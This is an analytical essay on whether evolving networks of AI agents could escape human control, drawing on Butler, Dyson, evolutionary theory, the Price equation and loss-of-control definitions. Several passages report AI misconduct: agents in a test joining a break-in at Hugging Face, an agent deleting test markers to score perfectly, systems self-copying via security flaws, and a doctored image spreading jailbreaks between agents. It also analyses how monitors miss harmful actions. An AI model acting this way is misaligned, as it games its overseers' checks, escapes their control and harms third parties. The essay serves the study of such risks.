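# Evolving networks of AI systems: whether they could leave human control behind, and what would make the outcome symbiotic or adversarial

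## The question, and where it came from

An evolving network of AI systems is a population of connected AI programs that people or other programs copy, alter and select over successive generations. The first question is whether such a network could pass beyond effective human control, meaning people's practical ability to see what a system does, correct it, stop it and decide what replaces it. The second is what would make the network's later relationship with people good for both sides, and what would make it hostile or parasitic.

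It is easy to run the two parts together, but they come apart in both directions. Suppose a port hands its scheduling to a few hundred AI programs that trade berths and crane time with one another. Ships turn round faster and nobody is worse off. After five years, though, no one at the port can follow the schedule, change it without halting the traffic, or run the place by hand. The staff have lost most of their control to a system that has so far done them only good. Now take a program that deceives its user or steals from a third party. It is acting against people, and if its operator notices and shuts it down, control has held. ("Hostile" describes conduct here: harm done in pursuit of some goal, or of the program's own spread. It doesn't imply hatred.)

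The two questions also need different evidence. Whether control can last depends on what people can observe and undo, while whether the relationship is symbiotic or adversarial depends on what behaviour gets a program copied. The questions are linked because people who can still switch programs off can also keep the harmful ones from spreading.

### Models, agents and networks

Most of the programs at issue run on an AI model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a page of text, into an output, such as the words that should come next. What the model does depends on numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer runs the model on an enormous number of examples, compares each output with a target or scores it, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt. After enough rounds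 the model can translate, write software or summarise a contract, but its developers usually cannot say which weights account for which ability. Engineers can read a conventional program's instructions to find out why it misbehaves, but nobody can read a model that way, which is one reason human control over it is in question.

The weights are also a file, and whoever holds it can copy it exactly, run thousands of copies at once, or train it further into a variant. Deployment means putting a trained model to work for users, in practice by running many copies. AI systems that inherit weights, training methods or instructions from a common source form a lineage.

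An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as code, files and the internet, so it can do more than a model that only answers questions. The model receives the task and produces a command, ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model produces the next command. This loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. An agent network is many AI agents that exchange messages, files or services and so affect one another's behaviour. Alignment means that an AI system acts in ways that benefit people as they intend. It is separate from ability, and an agent can have either without the other.

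### Dependence as a reason for kindness

The idea that machines evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published in 1859. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer and later a novelist, who had recently read Darwin. The letter described machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals.

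The letter is at least half a joke, but it contains a mechanism. In natural selection, a population changes because some inherited variants spread faster than others. Butler argued that machines change in a similar way, because people keep and improve the ones that are useful to them and let the rest die out. He thought this human selection worked faster than nature's, so that machines carry fewer useless leftovers than animals do. His one example was the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, the remnant of a broad foot that once kept the heat off the table.

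Butler then drew two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. The first was that machines would keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and that people might live quite comfortably that way. Machines would treat them kindly because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals": they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Yet he ended the letter by calling for an immediate "war to the death" against every machine. He added that if anyone thought such a war impossible, that only proved that human servitude had already begun.

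The comfortable ending differs from the war in how long machines depend on people, and he contradicts himself on this point within a page. He writes that machine reproduction will "remain always in our hands". A few lines later, he says that machines depend entirely on people only until they develop reproductive organs of their own, which people want to happen, and that machinery is already helping to make machinery.

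The conjecture has a second weakness, which would remain even if the dependence were permanent. Farmers depend on sheep and eat them. Butler saw the difficulty and answered that machines cannot eat people, but this doesn't resolve the general problem. Needing a species is a reason to keep enough of it alive and working, which may fall far short of treating it well. Even if machines as a group depend on people, that doesn't favour a machine that helps people over a rival that leaves the helping to others. Lo and Zhao (2026) start from this gap in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* and set out to test the conjecture with a formal model.

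Butler kept returning to the subject. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a people who long ago fought the war on machines and destroyed most of their inventions. In another piece, he wrote as a spokesman for the machines, who plan to take control without a war by exploiting man's enthusiasm, "to make him develop us to the utmost, and find himself enslaved unawares". The biologist Lynn Margulis quotes this passage in *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998), a book review in Times Higher Education.

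### Outgrowing the partnership

Butler had no example of a machine that copied itself, but by 1990 there were many computer viruses. In the autumn of 1988, one had spread across the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, and halted computing at major universities and national laboratories. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that human-designed organisms able to reproduce and evolve would appear within fifty to a hundred years. They wrote that these might be "the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity".

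Their argument starts from the virus. It copies itself, stores a description of itself and draws on the energy of its host computer, so it meets most of the criteria for life that Farmer and Belin list. Where it falls short is in evolving. A random change to a computer program nearly always breaks it, and so new strains of virus come from human programmers. They did not take this need for people as a reason to dismiss the comparison with life, since many natural organisms cannot exist without others either. They called the relation symbiotic. (Symbiosis is a lasting close association between different kinds of organism or system, whether or not both gain.)

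Useful programs would follow the same path at first. People would edit a program's "genome", its stored description, to suit some commercial purpose, and both people and programs would benefit. Farmer and Belin named this "symbiotic Lamarckian evolution", after the naturalist Lamarck, who wrongly believed that animals pass on traits acquired during life. Designers do something similar when they put a new improvement straight into the next generation of a program. They don't have to wait for a chance mutation, so the process is very fast. Because a program's genome sits in computer memory in a form that is easy to change, programs can take over the editing from people. The partnership would then give way to self-modifying, autonomous tools, which might compete with people.

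The argument depends mostly on that last step, which has the least support. Farmer and Belin appeal to economic and political pressure, which may well explain why programs would grow more sophisticated, but does not show that a program able to edit its own descendants would edit out their usefulness to people. They leave this open, and say that the forces that create artificial organisms will shape them. They are firmest about the military case, where they warn that once self-reproducing war machines are in place, an agreement to dismantle them may come too late, even if everyone sincerely wants it.

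### No one at the controls

In both accounts so far, the machine or the program evolves. In *Darwin among the machines* (1997), a book that takes its title from Butler, the historian George Dyson instead describes the evolution of the whole worldwide network of computers and the code that moves through it.

Dyson's best evidence is an experiment from 1953. At the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the mathematician Nils Barricelli filled 512 cells of an early computer's memory with numbers drawn from a shuffled pack of cards, and let simple rules copy the numbers from one generation to the next. A number could reproduce only when different numbers were present, so numbers did better in groups. According to Dyson, parasites soon appeared, many of them single numbers, which reproduced faster than the complex groups, overwhelmed them and stopped evolution. Barricelli then limited each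 parasite to reproducing once per generation. The parasites lost their advantage, and he reported that what would have been a dangerous parasite under other conditions could now develop into a harmless or even useful partner.

This is a toy model, and Barricelli himself warned against attributing too many properties of living things to his numbers. Still, it is relevant to what makes an outcome symbiotic or adversarial, because the rules for reproduction did much to determine whether the numbers became parasites or partners. It is also relevant to human control, because someone outside the system could change those rules.

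Dyson extended the pattern from Barricelli's numbers to operating systems and then to software on the internet, with people as its "symbiotic hosts". He also addressed the objection that people design and copy software, whereas organisms reproduce by themselves. He answered that software corresponds to DNA, not to a whole organism. DNA also needs a cell to be copied, so a program's need for a host strengthens the comparison.

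That is a fair answer about copying, but it is weaker against the rest of the objection, because the people who host software also choose which software to run, and a cell doesn't choose among genomes. *Global Intelligence* (Manvar and Zafuta, 2011), a student paper on the book, credits Dyson with seeing this difficulty. On their reading, he thought machines could count as independent of people only if they modified themselves and were selected by nature instead of by people.

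In this picture, people are part of the evolving system. Dyson remarks in Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?*, a 1997 article on the book, that the internet would stop almost at once without the office workers at their computers. People might remain partners in the system, but the article stresses the danger that human intelligence could waste away inside a larger system that no longer uses it.

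By 2019 Dyson thought people had largely lost control of the machines. Programmers once controlled machines by writing their instructions, he argued, but now machines give instructions to other machines, and most people spend their days following directions from a computer. *Childhood's End* (Dyson, 2019) gives the example of a live traffic map. When enough drivers follow the map, it directs the traffic, and the only model of the traffic is the traffic itself. "No one is at the controls," Dyson concludes. None of this requires a hostile or even especially clever machine.

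The example doesn't fully support his conclusion. The company behind the map can change how it routes cars, or withdraw it tomorrow. The drivers can't do either, and neither can the towns whose side streets fill up. Human control still exists in this case, though it has become narrower and harder to exercise, and fewer people hold it. A network with no such company behind it, or one that people depended on too much to switch off, would better support his conclusion.

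### What has changed since

None of these writers had seen a program that could finish an afternoon's skilled work unattended. AI agents now sometimes do this. By OpenAI's own estimate, its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours without human intervention in October 2026, up from 13% in March (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*).

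Agents also work in large groups. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that in September 2026 it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical problem about the equations of fluid flow. Two months earlier, about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test had joined in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dyson had to stretch the word "network" to cover web pages, operating systems and their users, but these groups are networks of agents in the ordinary sense, and their members can write and run code.

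### Four possible outcomes

Control may be kept or lost, and the relation may be beneficial or harmful. That gives four outcomes.

| | Relation beneficial to people | Relation harmful to people |
|---|---|---|
| **Control kept** | Agents do useful work, and people can still correct, stop and replace them. | Agents deceive, steal or fight, or people's own skills decay through disuse, while someone still has the power to step in. |
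| **Control lost** | People can no longer correct or stop the network, but it goes on supporting them. | The network takes resources that people need, or attacks them, and nobody can stop it. |

The top right-hand outcome is easy to overlook. Control always belongs to a particular person or group, so a government or company may be fully able to stop a network that harms other people but prefer to let it run. Farmer and Belin's war machines would start in this category, while people could still dismantle them.

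It is debatable whether the bottom left-hand outcome should be called "beneficial". It includes Butler's well-kept human pets and, more or less, the people in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), which Dyson cites, as do Farmer and Belin. In the novel, benevolent Overlords come to Earth, and human children turn into something far greater than their parents, who can take no part in it. Farmer and Belin call such a future bittersweet, while Dyson says only that the novel does not end well. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will count the loss of control as a harm, however good the care is. Evidence about AI agents can bear on whether people would survive and prosper in such a world and whether the arrangement would last, but it cannot settle whether the loss of control is itself a harm.

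A population of AI systems could also move from one outcome to another. In Farmer and Belin's account, humans at first keep control and both sides benefit, but humans lose control later as the programs take over editing their own descendants. Butler's two conclusions amount to different answers about what happens to the mutual benefit after that.

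## When a population of AI systems counts as evolving

Butler applied the idea of evolution to tobacco pipes and Dyson applied it to the whole internet, so it is unclear what wouldn't qualify. Biologists have a stricter test. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of the population differ from one another (variation). Some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (unequal spread). Offspring tend to resemble their parents in how fast they spread (inheritance). As long as all three hold, the population will change by natural selection.

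The conditions require neither genes nor life. Lewontin allowed for cultural inheritance. He also described experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, and the ones that copied faster took over the mixture. One mutant tolerated a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, selection strongly favored the mutant, which doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original doubled every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, and selection favored neither. For the same reason, if two versions of an AI model do equally well in a developer's tests, that is weak evidence that they would spread equally well after release.

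Scarcity isn't necessary either. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share of the population grows, even though it takes nothing from the other.

### Four kinds of AI population

To apply the conditions to AI, we have to decide what the individuals are. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) points out that we can't talk about inheritance and fitness without knowing which organism is the parent of which. With AI, this is often unclear. For example, when a company starts a second copy of a model, that could count as reproduction or just as more of the same model.

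The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators from interactors. A replicator, such as a gene, makes copies of itself or passes on its structure. An interactor, such as an animal's body, interacts with its environment as a single unit, and its success determines which replicators multiply. In AI, the weights file is a replicator and the running agent is an interactor. Customers deal only with the agent, and its work affects whether anyone copies the file.

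| Population | Individual | Generation | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of one model | A running copy | Each start of new copies | All the weights, unchanged |
| Fine-tuned family | A version of the model | One round of further training | The parent's weights, slightly altered |
| Distilled models | A model trained on another's outputs | One teacher-to-student training run | Behaviour, without the weights |
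| Instructions, skills and memory files | A text or piece of code that agents load | One reading and rewriting | The content, exact or reworded |

A population of identical copies does not count as evolving, even if it grows from ten thousand to a million, because it has no inherited variation. The copies accumulate different conversations as they do different work, but those differences disappear when the session ends unless something saves them. A developer's update to every copy at once doesn't count as evolution here either. *Population Thinking and the Uniqueness of Biological Entities* describes this kind of change as transformational, meaning that every member changes in the same way. In variational change, the kind Darwin described, individual members can stay the same while the proportions of different variants shift.

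Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a narrower set of examples. Families of fine-tuned models easily meet Lewontin's three conditions: the versions differ, each inherits most of its abilities from its parent, and developers build the next versions on the popular ones. Developers also make adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, and merges, which blend the weights of several models. A merge has more than one parent, as a child does. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for the developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of adapters, merges, instructions and memory states. People do nearly all the copying in these families, which matters a great deal for control but does not affect whether the families meet Lewontin's conditions.

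In distillation, developers train a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The student resembles the teacher even though no weights are copied, and Lewontin's third condition requires only resemblance. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel describes research at Anthropic, an AI company, in which a teacher model that preferred owls produced training data made up only of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The result suggests that developers can't always tell from reading the training data what a student will inherit.

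Instructions, skills and memory files are the hardest to classify. A skill is a written procedure or piece of code that an agent can load when needed. An agent may save a note on what worked, and other agents may load it, improve it and save their own versions. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, agents similarly tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones, reaching a proposed solution in about 88 hours. Lo and Zhao (2026) say in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that such a search resembles evolution. If so, the findings multiplied and changed, though the models need not have changed.

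Inheritance is the weakest part of the case for calling this evolution. An agent can copy a file exactly, but it may instead read the file, interpret it and write something similar. Human culture works like this too, and Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) warn in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that models of cultural selection have tended to leave out how much people reconstruct ideas when they pass them on. If each rewrite changes a note too much, a useful variant is lost before it can spread. Changes to a memory file that only one agent ever reads count as learning rather than evolution.

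A population can therefore be static at one level and evolving at another, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin gives the example of a mould, *Aspergillus*, in which a mutant particle inside the cell suppresses the normal kind. Selection within the cell alone would let the mutant take over, but a mould with only mutant particles dies, so moulds with both kinds persist. A habit that spread among a company's AI agents while driving the company out of business would be a similar case.

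### How much of a change is selection?

Even where a population meets the three conditions, something other than selection may be changing it. An equation due to the geneticist George Price separates the two. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, uses it to examine cultural change, and AI raises much the same problem. One way to write it is:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

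Here *z* is the amount of a trait an individual has, and *w* is its fitness, the number of offspring it leaves. A bar means the average over the population, so the left-hand side is average fitness times the change in the average trait over one generation. The selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the last term, the transmission term, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E is the average, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

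In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA accurately and mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. A steady trend in an animal species' body shape is therefore good evidence of selection. With AI the term can be large, because developers retrain models between generations in directions they choose.

Suppose two variants of an AI system, A and B, start out equally common, and in each generation A grows by a factor of 1.1 and B by a factor of 1.0. If *z* is 1 for A and 0 for B, the average of *z* is A's share of the population. In the first generation, average fitness is 1.05 and the covariance between fitness and *z* is 0.025, so A's share rises by 0.025/1.05, or about 2.4 percentage points. A change that small would be easy to miss, but after ten generations A has grown by a factor of 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.59, while B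 has not grown at all, and A makes up about 72% of the population.

Now suppose that developers prefer B and retrain some of A's offspring into B in every generation. To hold the shares at half and half, the transmission term has to be −0.025, which means retraining one in 22 of A's offspring (about 4.5%) each generation. To eliminate A, they must retrain more than one in 11 (about 9%) each generation. At any lower rate, A persists at the share where the two terms cancel. At 2%, for example, A settles at 78% of the population. If the developers wait ten generations to begin, they must convert about 31% of the A systems at once to get back to half, and then retrain one in 22 of A's offspring each generation to stay there.

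The numbers are invented, and real variants don't grow at fixed rates, but the example suggests that a modest effort can offset a modest advantage for as long as the effort continues. The developers don't have to tell A from B, because they can retrain a random one in 22 of the whole population towards B, and any B in that sample stays the same. But they have to know that they want B, and they have to be able to reach the copies. For copies on computers they can't reach, only the selection term remains. The length of a generation also matters. Ten generations take a decade if each is a yearly release, but might take an afternoon if each is a rewrite of a memory file that agents share.

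The equation describes a change that has already happened and, as Nettle stresses, doesn't predict the next one. It is useful for avoiding the mistake of inferring a trend's cause from the trend alone. Nettle illustrates this by simulating 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each of whom learns from five singers in the previous generation. Songs get simpler in all three of his simulations, and the graphs of average complexity look almost identical, but the causes differ. In the first, learners prefer singers with simple songs. In the second, they pick their teachers at random but forget details and fill in something more obvious. In the third, they prefer singers with complicated songs but forget so much that the songs get simpler anyway.

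If each year's AI models flattered their users more than the last, the trend alone wouldn't show that selection favours flattery. Retraining might have caused the whole increase, or might even have outweighed selection against flattery. To find out, one would need to know which model descends from which and how widely each one spread. This need is a better argument for lineage records than the comparison with kennel clubs.

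### More or less Darwinian

Lewontin's test gives a yes or no answer. Godfrey-Smith instead places populations in a space, with a dimension for each property that affects how much natural selection can do. He defines a Darwinian population as any collection of things with the capacity to evolve by natural selection (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*), ranging from paradigm cases to marginal ones. Paradigm cases can produce complicated new structures, such as eyes in animals, while marginal ones may do little more than change the proportions of existing variants.

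One of the dimensions is how smoothly success varies with small changes. The computer viruses that Farmer and Belin wrote about rated low on this dimension, because a random change nearly always broke them. A small change to a large model's weights usually leaves it working but behaving slightly differently, so fine-tuned families are much closer to the paradigm than those viruses were.

AI systems fit the paradigm case less well on another dimension. In a paradigm case, individuals succeed or fail mostly because of their own traits, but a model may spread because its maker bundles it with office software or sells it below cost. When price and distribution determine which models spread, selection on the models' behavior can be weak even if some spread a thousand times further than others.

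Godfrey-Smith treats competition as a core attribute of paradigm populations. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends this view but adds that something more is needed. This doesn't quite contradict Lewontin's bacteria example, which shows only that *some* selection can happen without competition. AI lineages compete for computing power, capital and attention, according to Lo and Zhao's paper on coexistence. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* sets a stricter requirement, that the members of a population must affect one another's fitness. By that standard, two companies' agents that never draw on the same chips, customers or files belong to separate populations, and it makes little sense to ask which way "AI" as a whole is evolving.

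Generations of AI models also overlap, since old models often stay in service alongside their successors. Godfrey-Smith (2007) notes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the three-part summary fits populations of mixed ages only as an idealisation.

Putting this together, identical copies are outside the space, fine-tuned families are well inside it, and shared skills and memories combine plentiful variation with unreliable inheritance. For practical purposes Rana and Singh would replace the question of how capable a model is with "Can this system become a lineage?" They would look at an agent together with the software around it, and check for five things:

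- it can start new copies of itself without a person;
- its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass on;
- something varies them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging;
- rewards, benchmarks, market performance or the evasion of controls favour some variants over others;
- it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's workflows.

The middle three are close to Lewontin's conditions. The first and last affect whether a population could keep evolving without people, but they aren't required for evolution itself, since a population can evolve while people do all the copying.

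### Breeders and ecosystems

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels use this difference in an April 2026 PNAS paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such systems may soon emerge, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The PNAS paper describes two settings.

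In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and decide what to copy, so a population of AI systems can evolve quickly and still be under human control. Darwin took animal breeders as a model for natural selection, as the biologist Rob Brooks recalls in a Stuff article about the paper, and dogs and wheat show how far evolution directed by people can go. In the ecosystem scenario, there is no breeder, and whatever persists and spreads in an open environment gets copied, whether or not anyone wanted it.

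An AI system can succeed in evolutionary terms without being copied. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* treats the number of offspring as only one proxy for fitness, because survival also shapes what the future population contains. An agent that ran for years because too much depended on it to shut it down would have succeeded in this sense, even if it left no copies.

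Most AI development today is closer to breeding than to natural selection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, agents rewrite their own code, but people supplied the test that determines which versions are kept. People disagree about how secure this arrangement is. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and he thinks people will keep control of both for now.

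In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that a breeding programme could turn into an ecosystem. Breeders of complex AI have to judge it by its behaviour, as a farmer judges a bull by looking at it, and this can miss rare but catastrophic faults. The paper adds that AI systems in experiments have already copied themselves onto other computers by exploiting security weaknesses. It concedes that this ability did not evolve, but argues that it would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. This is a fair point, but for evolution to begin, the copies would also have to keep running, vary in ways that they pass on, and spread at different rates.

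The two scenarios leave out what may be the most common case, in which thousands of developers and many millions of users each decide which models to use, fine-tune or drop. People make all of these decisions, but no one sets the overall criterion, just as no speaker of English decides how English will change. People could steer the process if they agreed on what to select for, which makes it a different problem from software that copies itself beyond human control.

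### Blind, learned and designed change

The speed of evolution depends heavily on how new variants arise. In Darwinian change, mutations occur without regard to what would help, and selection sorts them afterwards. In Lamarckian change, individuals pass on what they have learned. A model can do this because training alters its weights and every later copy has the altered weights. In agent-directed change, the system also produces and tests modifications of itself. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of this approach, proposes an "evolver agent" that works out what went wrong, what to change and when.

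Lo and Zhao's paper on adaptation compares how fast lineages grow in a simple model. In every generation, each individual picks one of two actions. Only one works, the same one for everybody, and individuals who pick the other leave no offspring. A lineage whose members always pick the same action dies out the first time the other one works. In the lineages that grow fastest in the long run, the share of members picking each action matches how often it works, so if the first action works 60% of the time, 60% of the members pick it.

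Then the first action's chance of success rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already has the habit that suits the new odds, and all the others still pick the first action 40% of the time. The population therefore grows more slowly than it could, and the question is how many generations pass before this shortfall drops to 1% of its initial size.

| How habits change | Generations needed |
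|---|---|
| Darwinian: habits are fixed, and the lineage with the right one has to outgrow the rest | about 145 |
| Lamarckian: the others also close a tenth of the remaining gap each generation | about 22 |
| Agent-directed: they first try one variant, which closes a random share of the gap, up to half | about 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, with the best of ten variants | about 3.9 |

The Darwinian population improves slowly at first because the right habit starts out so rare that it makes almost no difference for many generations. The first 90% of the improvement takes 125 of the 145 generations. If nobody had the right habit at the start, the population would never acquire it, because the model contains no mutation. Learning avoids this delay, since everyone improves at once whether or not anyone began with the right habit. Search adds a further step towards that habit before learning starts,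 and with several variants an evaluator can discard the poor ones before anyone inherits them.

In this example, natural selection would be faster in the long run if learning closed less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation, so learning isn't faster by definition. The more important assumption is that learning and search always move in the right direction, which largely guarantees the result. There is also some evidence that such speeds may not last, as *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly.

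Lo and Zhao also work out that when the evaluator has the wrong target, agents converge on the wrong behaviour just as fast as they would on the right one. Having more variants speeds this up, and the measured scores keep improving throughout. Lo and Zhao cite a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that earned a perfect score by deleting the markers the test used to detect made-up tool use. *DarwinX* (2026), a project that evolves the software around an agent, found a milder version of the problem. The score that guided the evolution rose from about 0.5 to 1.0, but the agents solved only 68.3% of tasks they had not seen before.

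The Price equation separates Darwinian change, which falls under its selection term, from learning and self-design, which fall under its transmission term. If a population changes mainly through transmission, its direction depends on the changes made between parent and offspring. Developers make those changes when they retrain a model. Agents make them when they edit their own successors, which was the last and least supported step in Farmer and Belin's argument. Even in the agent-directed case of Lo and Zhao's model, the agents choose how many variants to try, but an external evaluator picks the best one. If the agents also wrote the tests, only natural selection would remain in that model to correct a mistaken target, and it corrects small mistakes slowly.

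## What effective control over a network means, and how it could be lost

Effective human control over a network of AI systems means being able to see what the systems do, correct them, stop them and decide which systems come next, for example by writing the tests used to select them. A right to these abilities is neither necessary nor sufficient for having them.

At the port whose agents run the schedule, the staff can see what the agents are doing if someone can work out why a ship is waiting while there is still time to act. A complete log of the agents' messages doesn't help if reading it would take a month. The staff can correct the agents if a new rule actually changes the schedule. They can stop the agents if the port can still unload ships, or at least keep them safe, with the agents switched off. And they can decide what comes next if they could turn down the supplier's new version,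 pick another supplier or go back to doing the work by hand.

Legal authority and ownership do not guarantee effective control. The port authority may have the power to order the agents off, and the port company may own the software, but the port would still need another way to unload ships. Putting a person "in the loop" doesn't help much either if that person is a duty manager who must approve every change, has no other schedule to compare it with and gets the blame for any delay. Conversely, an engineer with the right password may have a good deal of control that nobody ever gave her.

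In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough different responses to match the different things that can go wrong, known in cybernetics as requisite variety. Port staff who can only switch everything off don't have enough responses, and will put up with many small faults before they use the switch. On this definition, people could stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems that supply it. But Chin and colleagues also require that people can reset their goals. Ships at the port turn round faster than ever, which meets the staff's current goal, but if the staff came to care more about quiet nights than about speed and couldn't get the schedule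 changed, they would have lost control on either definition.

### Where the official definitions draw the line

California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both cover loss of control. Yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition that people could act on, either in the literature on AI or in other safety-critical industries. The EU code, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), comes close to covering the four abilities when it refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It leaves out the ability to see what the model does, and it concerns one model, whereas a network may contain many.

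The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a much stricter definition. In its loss of control scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An incident in which agents ran uncontrolled for a week before their operators shut them down wouldn't qualify. This definition is reasonable for identifying catastrophes but less useful for noticing that one is approaching, because people can lose the four abilities one at a time and by degrees.

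The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording suits a network that people depend on, because they may know how to regain control by switching it off, but doing so may do too much harm.

The 2026 edition also separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, in which people come to rely on them too heavily. It assesses only active loss, which according to the report would require AI systems that are able to undermine oversight, inclined to do so, and deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026 it concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk, partly because agents lost their way in long tasks. Agents have improved quickly at such tasks since then.

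### Controlling every agent but not the network

People may have all four abilities over each agent and still lack them over the network, because an agent can work as intended where it is and contribute to serious harm elsewhere. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small experiment. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite it answered ten factual questions about each article. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That is a relative loss of roughly 6% per rewrite, which an editor checking any one of them might let through. Newer models would presumably do better, but chains of agents can also be longer. At a loss of 1% per step, the same decline takes about 47 steps.

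Other faults multiply as they spread. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and others in which a single doctored image made agents break their safety rules, and the agents passed it on in ordinary exchanges. In networks of up to a million agents, the number of steps needed to compromise the network grew only logarithmically with its size. If the number of affected agents doubles every minute, for instance, a fault can reach a million agents in about 20 minutes, and an operator who needs an hour to stop an agent has little chance of containing it.

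Aligning each system individually doesn't solve the problem either. Two agents that each serve their owner faithfully can still draw the owners into a conflict neither wanted. Several models that each pass a safety test can together carry out a cyberattack if someone splits it into steps that look harmless.

Many agents also run on the same few models, so they may fail at the same time and in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence for this in deployed systems is still limited. Sharing models gives developers some control back, because correcting one model corrects every agent that runs on it. But the correction may disrupt every hospital and bank that relies on the model.

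Unclear responsibility also weakens control, though less visibly. If ten companies' agents together crash a market, each company may be able to stop its own agent, but none may realise that it should. The law gives them only a weak incentive to act because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, neither the developer nor the user may be liable for a harm that they didn't intend and couldn't reasonably have expected. Even when it is clear who is responsible for each agent, a court still has to divide the blame. The existing doctrine of joint and several liability could help, since it lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties.

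### The speed gap

Seeing and correcting take time, and people's time doesn't grow with the network. Suppose the port's agents take 1,000 consequential actions an hour and a person needs three minutes to review one. The number of reviewers on duty has to be

$$\frac{\text{actions per hour} \times \text{minutes per review}}{60} = \frac{1000 \times 3}{60} = 50$$

If activity doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, and the port then needs 400 people on duty at any moment. Covering every hour of the week with people who each work 40 hours takes 4.2 people per post, so the total staff would have to grow from 210 to 1,680.

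If the port instead keeps 50 reviewers on duty, a person still approves every action, but has 22.5 seconds to review each one after a year and under three seconds after two.

These figures are invented, and a sensible port wouldn't review every action. After a year, 50 reviewers could properly check a random one in eight. Their sample would have about a 95% chance of including a fault that occurred 23 times. But they would have a seven-in-eight chance of missing a single disastrous action, which is what the port most needs to catch. The port would do better to sort actions by how much damage they could do and how hard they would be to undo, and keep the three-minute reviews for the worst, though a person or a system would have to do the sorting.

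Other AI systems could do the monitoring, since monitors can multiply as fast as the agents they watch. If they pass one action in 100 to a person, the 8,000 actions an hour reached a year later would produce 80 for review, which four reviewers can handle. This is a good answer, and the fact that the monitors are AI is not enough reason to dismiss it, since people have long delegated monitoring to auditors and smoke alarms.

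But the reviewers now see only what the monitor flags. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, or eight an hour, and the monitor misses 5% of them. About ten harmful actions a day get through. If the port adds a second monitor with the same miss rate, and the two fail independently, the number falls to about one every two days. If both monitors run on the same model and miss the same actions, it stays at about ten a day.

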